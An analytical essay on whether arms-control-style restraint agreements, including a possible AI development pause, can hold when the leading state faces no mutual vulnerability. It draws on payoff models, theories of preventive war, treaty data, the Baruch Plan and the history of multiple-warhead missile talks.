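# Can technology restraint agreements hold when the leading side faces no mutual vulnerability?

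## What mutual vulnerability does, and which agreements lacked it

In a technology restraint agreement, states forgo or limit a technology that they could develop, own or use. Most of the familiar examples concern weapons and are called arms control. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a state needs to judge that the other side also sees a benefit in the deal, but does not need to trust it.

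For the United States and the Soviet Union, much of the benefit of restraint came from the fact that neither could hope to disarm the other of its nuclear weapons. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can inflict unacceptable damage on the other, whatever the other does first. Competition over artificial intelligence may produce nothing similar. Companies and governments are racing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a state that expects to win that race outright may see little reason to restrain itself. Whether restraint can hold in such a case is an open question, and most of the evidence on it comes from the Cold War.

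### How vulnerability makes restraint attractive

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, because an attacker had to defeat its army before reaching its cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons broke this link, because a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. No defence or disarming strike is reliable against a state that has invested in a secure second strike, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not made it any more able to invade North Korea, or noticeably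 more able to coerce the regime into giving up its weapons.

When two countries can each destroy the other, more weapons add little to either's security. Suppose each has a thousand warheads that would survive an attack, and a hundred would be enough to ruin either country. If one side builds five hundred more, its own cities are still just as exposed, and it can do nothing to the other that it could not do already. Five hundred hidden warheads would change just as little, so each side can accept inspections that might miss some. A limit therefore takes little security from either side, and it saves both of them money.

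The superpowers kept building weapons even though mutual vulnerability should have made extra ones useless. States can try to escape vulnerability by building missile defences or weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's forces before launch, and each has to guess whether the other is trying. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off. Reciprocal restraint can therefore benefit two rivals even when neither would hold back alone, a point that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies to AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, fits this logic because each superpower agreed to leave itself exposed.

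Mutual vulnerability calms a rivalry only while both sides believe in it and expect it to last. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a state might attack first because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if that is technically impossible.

### When one side expects to win

The leader is the side ahead in a technology, and the laggard is the side behind. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that its holder can get its way on all matters of power and keep that position. For a leader that expects such an advantage, the last step of progress, unlike an extra warhead, may be worth more than all the earlier ones because it ends the contest. Stopping short means giving up that advantage, and a little hidden progress by either side could decide the outcome. Daley (2026) therefore warns in *Proving the Negative* that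 an AI race may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

How much this matters depends on the size of the prize and how sure the leader is of winning it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause together. As the winner's advantage shrinks, a smaller expected cost from losing control of the technology is enough to make the pause stable. When both states are confident that superintelligence is possible and put a low enough cost on catastrophe, the frontrunner becomes confident of winning and the laggard becomes desperate. With moderate uncertainty, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side knows that anyone can win. These results come from a model's assumptions, not from evidence about governments, but they show that being ahead is different from expecting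 to win everything.

A leader can also keep its lead under a freeze. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a joint pause keeps the gap between the two countries fixed, but if the leader pauses alone for more than twelve months, the follower overtakes it. A leader worried about accidents might therefore accept a joint pause. A leader that expects and wants final victory has little reason to accept one, because a freeze would let it keep its lead but not win.

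The laggard also faces a commitment problem, which arises when a promise fails to reassure because its maker will later have the power and the motive to break it. The leader might promise, for example, to share the gains or never to use its advantage for coercion. The problem is milder between mutually vulnerable states because the victim of a broken promise can still hurt the state that broke it. A laggard facing a decisive advantage could not retaliate.

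### The working parts of an agreement

An agreement can fail at several points, and an imbalance between the parties affects each one differently. The parties first need an incentive to sign. Each then has to worry that another will defect, which means breaking the agreement, secretly or openly, while others keep it. The most dangerous form of defection is breakout, which means reaching the forbidden capability before the other parties can respond. A party that breaks out gains little under mutual vulnerability, but in a race for a decisive advantage it might win that advantage.

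States guard against defection by monitoring, which collects evidence of what a party does, and verification, which judges from that evidence whether the party complies. Satellites can do some of the monitoring from a distance, but on-site inspections involve a transparency–security trade-off, because access that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses an adversary can exploit. In Egel and Vaynman's example, an inspection that confirms a military base has no banned weapons may also show what else the base contains, or make it easier to attack later.

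Someone then has to respond to a violation. In most arms control, the basic punishment is to violate the agreement in return or withdraw from it, which, as Egel and Vaynman note, wrecks the whole agreement. This punishment suits equals, but a leader has less to fear from a laggard's threat to resume building than an equal would, because the laggard may not catch up. Exit raises the same difficulty even without cheating, since a party whose prospects improve may leave.

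An AI agreement must first settle what to limit. Many proposals choose training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the reasoning is that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so a government might control them somewhat as it controls the uranium and plutonium for bombs. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

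### Three arrangements that often go under one name

Writers who draw lessons for AI from history tend to compare very different arrangements. Reciprocal limits between rivals are the closest to what people usually mean by arms control. Each side accepts a constraint in exchange for the other's, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty and in the 1987 treaty that banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. If one side cheats, the other knows whom to respond to and how.

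In a general renunciation, many states give up a weapon altogether, including states that never had it or wanted it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the main example here. Each member commits to a common standard of behaviour instead of trading a particular concession with a particular rival, so the response to a violation is vague.

A denial regime is an arrangement among suppliers to keep a technology from a rival that is not a party to it. One example was CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. Because the Soviet Union never joined CoCom, it could not defect, and the members did not have to trust it. They did have to worry about one another and about companies in their own countries that wanted the sales. CoCom is therefore evidence about enforcement within a coalition. It is not a precedent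 for a treaty between the United States and China, because it provides no evidence about whether rivals can trust each other's promises.

In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, most members renounced nuclear weapons, while the treaty recognised five states as nuclear powers. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argued in 2025 that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability and found a shared interest in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. They contrast it with the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve US dominance.

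The order of events fits their claim, but the two powers also had a second motive. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, expected eight more states to be able to have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that Washington and Moscow formed a tacit partnership against this spread. Two powers can fear newcomers whether or not they can destroy each other. The NPT also required little of the leading powers. As the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* observes, the system the treaty created has safeguarded the nuclear powers' dominance for decades. The treaty therefore shows two leaders cooperating to stay ahead of everyone else, rather than one leader restraining itself for the sake of a state behind it.

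### Vulnerability within a technology, and vulnerability overall

Two states that cannot threaten each other with the technology they are limiting may still be able to destroy each other by other means. The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it had no biological arsenal with which to answer a Soviet one. The two countries were therefore not mutually vulnerable to biological weapons, but nuclear deterrence applied to both throughout.

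| Arrangement | Who accepted limits | Mutual vulnerability within the technology | Mutual vulnerability overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Both superpowers | Yes, through nuclear missiles | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All members | No | Yes, between the superpowers |
| NPT | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Only among nuclear powers | Only among nuclear powers |
| CoCom | The suppliers, on their own exports | No | Yes, for most of its life |
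| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Mainly Iran | No | No |

Nuclear deterrence complicates every Cold War case. Where restraint held between the superpowers, deterrence may have made it tolerable, because a state can risk giving up one weapon when another protects it. No superpower agreement of the period can show what either side would have done without that protection. Failures are more informative, because if a superpower cheated on a limit while nuclear deterrence was in force, then overall mutual vulnerability was not enough to secure compliance.

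The weapon's usefulness also affects restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes restraint on chemical and biological weapons partly to their limited use, since they are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. Its author considers AI extremely valuable to both armies and economies. This is one person's qualitative judgement, but it offers a reason for renouncing biological weapons that is unrelated to vulnerability and would not apply to AI.

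A state that leads in AI could still be vulnerable to its rival overall. Fearon argues that even a state with vastly better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival would have many ways to deliver a bomb. If so, the AI case looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention than a world without mutual vulnerability, since the leader would have nothing to fear from the laggard's AI but a great deal to fear from its other weapons.

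### What a count of treaties can show

The broadest evidence for a link between vulnerability and verified restraint comes from a database of arms control agreements since 1817, built by the *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* project at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, followed a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, from strongest to weakest: an independent body could check compliance, states only reported on themselves, states could only consult each other, or there was no oversight. The last group was the largest, at nearly 40%. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the last treaty limiting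 US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

The team concludes from this that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". The pattern is striking, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. The United States and Russia could still destroy each other in the 2000s, when the number of new verified agreements fell to zero. Their vulnerability stayed roughly the same, so it cannot explain the fall. Perhaps a change in trust can, but a tally of treaties does not measure trust. The tally also leaves out failed negotiations and rivals who never negotiated, so it cannot show how often either vulnerable or secure states reach agreements.

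The label "independent" also groups together two different political achievements, admitting a rival's officers and admitting international civil servants. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

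Other teams at the same sprint used the same database but reached different explanations. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) asked why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. They found no significant relationship between ratification and a treaty's design, and argued from earlier research and individual cases that domestic politics was the more likely cause. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using measures such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. They attributed the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections.

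Symmetry and mutual vulnerability are different conditions, and one of Egel and Vaynman's leading cases had neither. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six larger powers ranks fourth, at 48.82, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the United States with destruction. They class it as an asymmetric bargain, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Thorough verification is therefore possible without mutual vulnerability, but in this case inspectors gained access to nuclear sites in Iran, the weaker party, and not to any in the United States.

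## When keeping an agreement pays: the incentives worked through with numbers

A restraint agreement holds only if every party prefers mutual restraint to an open race (the signing condition) and prefers keeping the agreement to cheating on it (the compliance condition). Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, express the compliance condition as a comparison between what a deal saves and the temptation to arm in secret. An example with invented numbers shows when each condition fails.

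### An agreement between equals

Suppose two equally matched states each earn 5 in every period when both hold back, and 3 in every period when both race, because racing is expensive and dangerous. A state that cheats while the other complies earns 8 for one period. The other side then finds out, and both race from then on. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff in the next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Earning 5 every period is then worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total, and earning 3 every period is worth 30.

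Both states sign, because the agreement is worth 50 to each and racing is worth 30. Both also comply, because cheating is worth only 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35. A state that cheats gains 3 at once but loses 2 in every later period, which adds up to 18 after discounting. Each side can enforce the agreement by starting to race again, so it needs no court or police force. The agreement is also fairly robust, since it holds for any discount factor of at least 0.6, and at 0.9 a state would have to cheat unnoticed for five periods before cheating was worth more than complying.

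### A prize that ends the contest

Suppose cheating leads to breakout with probability p. A side that succeeds wins a prize W, the value of everything it gets from the next period onward. If the attempt fails, both sides race as before. Cheating is then worth 8 + 0.9[pW + (1 − p)30], which exceeds the 50 that restraint is worth when W is greater than 30 + 16.7/p. With a one-in-five chance of breakout, W has to exceed about 113. With an even chance, it has to exceed only about 63, roughly a quarter more than restraint is worth, so a prize far short of world domination can break the agreement.

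Mutual vulnerability protects an agreement by keeping W low. If the loser can still destroy the winner's cities, the winner cannot dictate terms, and breakout leaves it roughly where an ordinary race would. Setting W at 30 brings the value of cheating back to 35, whatever the chance of breakout. Even an uncertain threat of retaliation helps. If there is an 80% chance that retaliation will leave the winner with nothing, a prize worth 200 to an unchallenged winner is worth only 40, and at 40 even certain breakout would not be worthwhile. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would mean meeting demanding technical conditions. A state that cannot meet them has a small W, however good its AI is.

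### A leader that would rather race

Now suppose the two states are no longer equals, and the leader earns 5.5 a period from racing. Racing is then worth 55 to it and restraint only 50, so it won't sign on these terms, and better inspections would make no difference. The problem is less visible if racing brings the leader slightly less, between about 4.7 and 5 a period. It will then sign and cheat, because a renewed race would lower its payoff too little to deter it.

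A leader might value racing this highly because it could win the race outright. Suppose it earns 3 a period from racing and has a 10% chance of winning each period, while the laggard has no chance. The leader will then refuse to sign if the prize for winning exceeds about 72. A large prize can therefore prevent an agreement as well as tempt parties to break one.

The laggard could pay the leader to hold back. Say racing is worth 5.5 a period to the leader and 1 to the laggard. If the laggard paid the leader 1 a period under the agreement, the leader would earn 6 and the laggard 4, so both would do better than in a race. The leader would also comply, since it would earn a total of 60 from restraint and 58.5 from cheating. This works when the leader's advantage is modest, but the laggard probably couldn't pay enough if winning the race would also give the leader control over it.

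Two published models suggest that being ahead can make a state more willing to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the contest still has a winner when both sides pause, so a frontrunner with a large lead has little to gain from rushing. The paper's formulas imply that a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning under a joint pause would rather pause if its rival does, even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the lost victory. This assumes that uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything. The laggard would pause only if losing control of the technology were at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

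*Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that the follower has the weaker reason to keep an agreement. In its main example, where each country gets half the control in a contested race, an agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. After that, growing computing power leaves too little time to respond to a secret advance. If the leader's share is 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Both models assume that a pause preserves the leader's prospects, so their results depend heavily on whether an agreement delays the prize or rules it out.

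### A disaster that nobody escapes

A successful breakout might also end in a disaster worth 0 to everyone, including the state that caused it. If the chance of this is q, the prize is worth only (1 − q)W on average, and the threshold at an even chance of breakout becomes 63/(1 − q). If q is 0.5, the prize must exceed about 127 for cheating to be better than keeping the agreement.

| Chance of breakout (p) | Prize needed, no risk of disaster | Prize needed, even chance of disaster |
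|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 197 | 393 |
| 0.2 | 113 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 127 |
| 1 | 47 | 93 |

Fear of disaster can therefore partly replace mutual vulnerability, even when the laggard cannot retaliate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race, such as misuse or AI systems with unintended goals, could create conditions for cooperation. The effect is stronger if a state regards disaster as worse than losing everything at stake. If disaster is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold at even chances of breakout and disaster rises from 127 to about 177.

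The same fear can weaken the punishment for cheating, because the victim has to be willing to race again. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes in its own scenario that an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival advancing would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to resume racing is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that neither country will accept the assumed burden of monitoring for long. These risks are assumptions rather than estimates, but comparing the scenarios shows that more danger does not always make an agreement more stable.

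### What the example simplifies

The worked example assumes that each side always detects cheating after one period, that a cheat gets one chance of breakout, and that everyone knows the payoffs. Slower detection matters much more once there is a prize. Suppose a cheat goes unnoticed for two periods, with a 20% chance of breakout in each, and earns 8 per period unless it breaks out first. The prize needed to tempt it falls from 113 to about 67. Faster detection raises it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if verification works almost in real time, a cheat may have only hours to complete a decisive action.

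Detection is never certain, and *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how likely it must be for an agreement to hold. Over the agreement's whole course, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. With these values, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. The required chance is this low only because breakout is worth little more than cooperation. If breakout were worth 16, the same formula would require a 90% chance. Monitoring also costs money, and with the model's prices and a year in which to respond, the two countries would pay for at most a 49% chance of detection, which is too low to deter a breakout worth more than about 3.9.

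### Promises when power is shifting

If racing and fighting are costly, the two sides should be able to find some division of the gains that both prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states can still miss such a bargain. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

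Preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before a rival grows stronger, is his main example of a commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1 a period, or 10 in total with the same discount factor of 0.9. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 1, so war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it. Next period, its rival's chance of winning will rise to 80%. The rival can then demand 90% of the good for ever, leaving the declining state with 1, the same as it would get from fighting. Even if the rival concedes everything today, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred to split the good equally for ever, which is worth 5 to each, but the rising state cannot bind itself to accept half once it can take more.

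As Fearon puts it, the declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It need not fear invasion, and neither state misunderstands the other. He cites German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

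*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind several apparently different routes to war. To avoid war, a temporarily weak state must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could gain by fighting now, but it can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to give once it is strong. If power shifts far and fast enough, that promise is too little to keep the rival from fighting. The shift can come from economic growth, the transfer of strategic territory, or a decision not to strike first, which gives the other side the chance to do so. Parties to an AI pause could face the same difficulty, since each period of compliance gives the other side another opportunity to break out.

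Powell's condition also shows why mutual vulnerability discourages war. For very patient states, war becomes rational when the expected shift in the chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of that value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot change by more than 100 points. Nuclear retaliation makes d very large, but an AI system that could disarm a rival would lower d again, just as it would raise W in the worked example.

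Powell describes a second mechanism, which does not depend on shifting power. A state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". For a leader in AI, part of the benefit of winning might likewise be never having to pay for another race.

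Repeated dealings normally help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. This fails when one of them may not survive to retaliate. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However much they care about the future, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, because a dead man cannot carry it out. In the worked example, more patience makes ordinary cheating less attractive because the punishment lasts for ever. But if a side that cheats has an even chance of a breakout that would bring it more than 7 a period for ever, no discount factor, however high, will make it comply, because the prize lasts as long as the punishment would have.

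### When nobody knows the size of the prize

Leaders rarely know W or p, because nobody has ever held a decisive advantage in AI and there are no established odds of a secret programme succeeding. Complying is more predictable than cheating, so this uncertainty ought to favour restraint, but the effect depends on how the state treats a small chance of an enormous gain. If a leader thinks breakout will probably be worth only 30, the same as an ordinary race, but sees a 10% chance that it is worth 1,000, the average is 127. That is about double the threshold of 63 at an even chance of breakout, so a leader that goes by averages will cheat. A leader that values no outcome at more than 300 would get an average of 57 and comply.

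*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* found that doubt about whether anyone can win favours a pause more reliably. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. The model's formulas imply that racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance to 82% when uncertainty is low, but only to 68% when that uncertainty doubles. A joint pause then becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 0.8 times the value of a safe victory, down from about 1.6 times.

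The laggard is uncertain too. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the laggard's survival. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance easier because there is less fear to remove. If each of the three conditions independently has a 50% chance of being true, the laggard faces a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may even dismiss the whole idea as science fiction. That would reduce the risk of preventive war, but it could also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

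The leader is likely to learn the size of the prize first, since it can test its own systems, and it may have good reason to hide what it finds. Revealing it does not always help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, the race is safer when information about capabilities is public rather than private, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome.

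## When the leader would not give up its lead: the Baruch Plan and multiple-warhead missiles

The United States twice discussed limits on a nuclear technology in which it was well ahead of the Soviet Union: the atomic bomb in 1946 and, from 1968, a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. Neither discussion produced a limit, and both times the Soviet Union tested its own version within about five years of the first American test. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to retaliate, but by 1969 each superpower could destroy the other, and the American lead was limited to multiple-warhead missiles.

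### An offer from the only nuclear power

In early 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, and hardly anyone knew how few there were. That January, military planners drew up a war plan based on 196 bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that even President Truman had no clear idea of the actual number.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb expected the Soviet Union to follow within a few years, and they wanted international control before it did. In March 1946 consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the State Department. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use, while states kept peaceful reactors under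 licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no one country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also hoped to treat reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, but this turned out to be impossible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal, and Baruch rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had met "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. The consultants had relied instead on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history.

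The veto probably mattered little, although it dominated the public argument. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by declaring war.

### Who gives something up first

The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would concede little in the early stages and could withdraw halfway through and lose almost nothing. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

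The Baruch Plan was an example of the commitment problem. Truman might have meant his promise to disarm, but he could not bind whoever was president when the plan reached its last stage. By then the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets that it could not take back, some of which might have helped American planners choose targets.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their veto. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to make the large concession first, before anyone knew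 whether the controls worked. Its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, but a Soviet programme could have continued in secret in the meantime.

Smaller steps might have reduced the risk to both sides by limiting what each could lose at any stage. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, had suggested starting with an open exchange of basic science, then phasing in inspections along with the exchange of more sensitive information. But he too left the concession that mattered most to Moscow, the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses, until the end.

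In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

### Was the offer sincere?

Oppenheimer's group seems to have believed that its plan could work. Truman was interested in a deal in early 1946 but had lost faith in one by the middle of the year, as relations with Moscow worsened. Most of the historians on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely think Baruch offered as much as he believed was safe, and was content to fail because failure would leave the United States ahead for decades. Another view is that he designed his plan as propaganda.

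The second reading is more convincing. Baruch kept much of a design whose drafters were sincere, and vanity explains some of his changes, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He could write terms that invited a refusal without wanting one, so long as he was comfortable with having no agreement.

The Soviet Union was unlikely to consent on any terms. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would not have rescued the talks. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. But historians know less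 about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and Washington never tested Stalin by offering to give up something important early on.

### A lead in warheads

In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, a history of the episode, hoping it would help negotiators prepare for a second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). During the first round, the United States had passed up a chance to limit multiple-warhead missiles, another weapon in which it led.

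A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, allows one missile to carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. They were also a cheap way to add firepower without adding missiles.

MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys. If each missile carries three accurate warheads, the attacker can target an equal enemy force with a third of its missiles. In June 1969 officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could deliver 3,200 warheads, or about three for every American land-based missile. Missiles on submarines would have survived such an attack, so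 neither country could have escaped retaliation, but each would have had more reason to fire early in a crisis.

A ban on MIRVs had to come before either side had tested them enough to rely on them, because satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but only on-site inspectors could count the warheads on a missile in its silo. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs from declassified records how Washington let that opportunity pass. The first American test took place on 16 August 1968. Days later, the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks at which President Johnson might have been willing to propose a ban. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year.

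That month Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, proposed a freeze called "Stop-Where-We-Are", which would have halted Soviet missile-building and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary, and President Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviets. In October Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". State Department staff still argued, in a memo of 13 March 1970, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (National Security Archive), that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best.

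### Two offers that neither side could accept

When formal negotiations opened in April 1970, each government proposed a ban that suited its own position.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had almost finished testing MIRVs, so a test ban would have limited it little while preventing the Soviet Union from developing a reliable system. American factories could still have built and stored MIRVs. Under the Soviet offer, Moscow could have caught up by testing while the Americans kept a proven weapon off their missiles, and Washington could not have checked Soviet factories.

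Kieninger argues, with good evidence, that Kissinger included inspections because he knew the Soviets would reject them. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, agreed with the State Department, the arms control agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. On 27 June 1970 McCloy complained to Nixon that the country was heading for a deal that "almost insures a new round of arms competition". The arms control scholar Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the American conditions also included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantling early-warning radars. He quotes Kissinger's memoirs, where Kissinger wrote that the offer gave Washington "the positive public posture" of having favoured broad limits.

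Coe and Vaynman attribute most failures of arms control to the trade-off between transparency and security. They argue that a belief in nuclear superiority cannot by itself prevent a deal, since even believers should want superiority at the lowest cost. The trade-off was severe in 1946, when adequate inspection would have exposed much of the Soviet Union. It explains the MIRV case poorly, because the most useful limit, a ban on flight tests, needed no access to Soviet territory. Smith told Kissinger in November 1969 that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might accept in return for halting its missile-building.

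Moscow might still have refused, but Nixon never allowed Smith to find out. Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs at the exploratory talks in late 1969, and Krepon thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapon.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but by an American count that June, the 1,710 permitted to the United States carried about 5,900 warheads, against a Soviet total of 3,700. In *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), American officials described the deal as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs". *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls this arms control for advantage, in which a state tries to limit its rival's strengths and protect its own. At a later meeting, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*,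 Nixon told his commanders not to slow any necessary tests "just to show good faith on SALT".

### How the lead ended

In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

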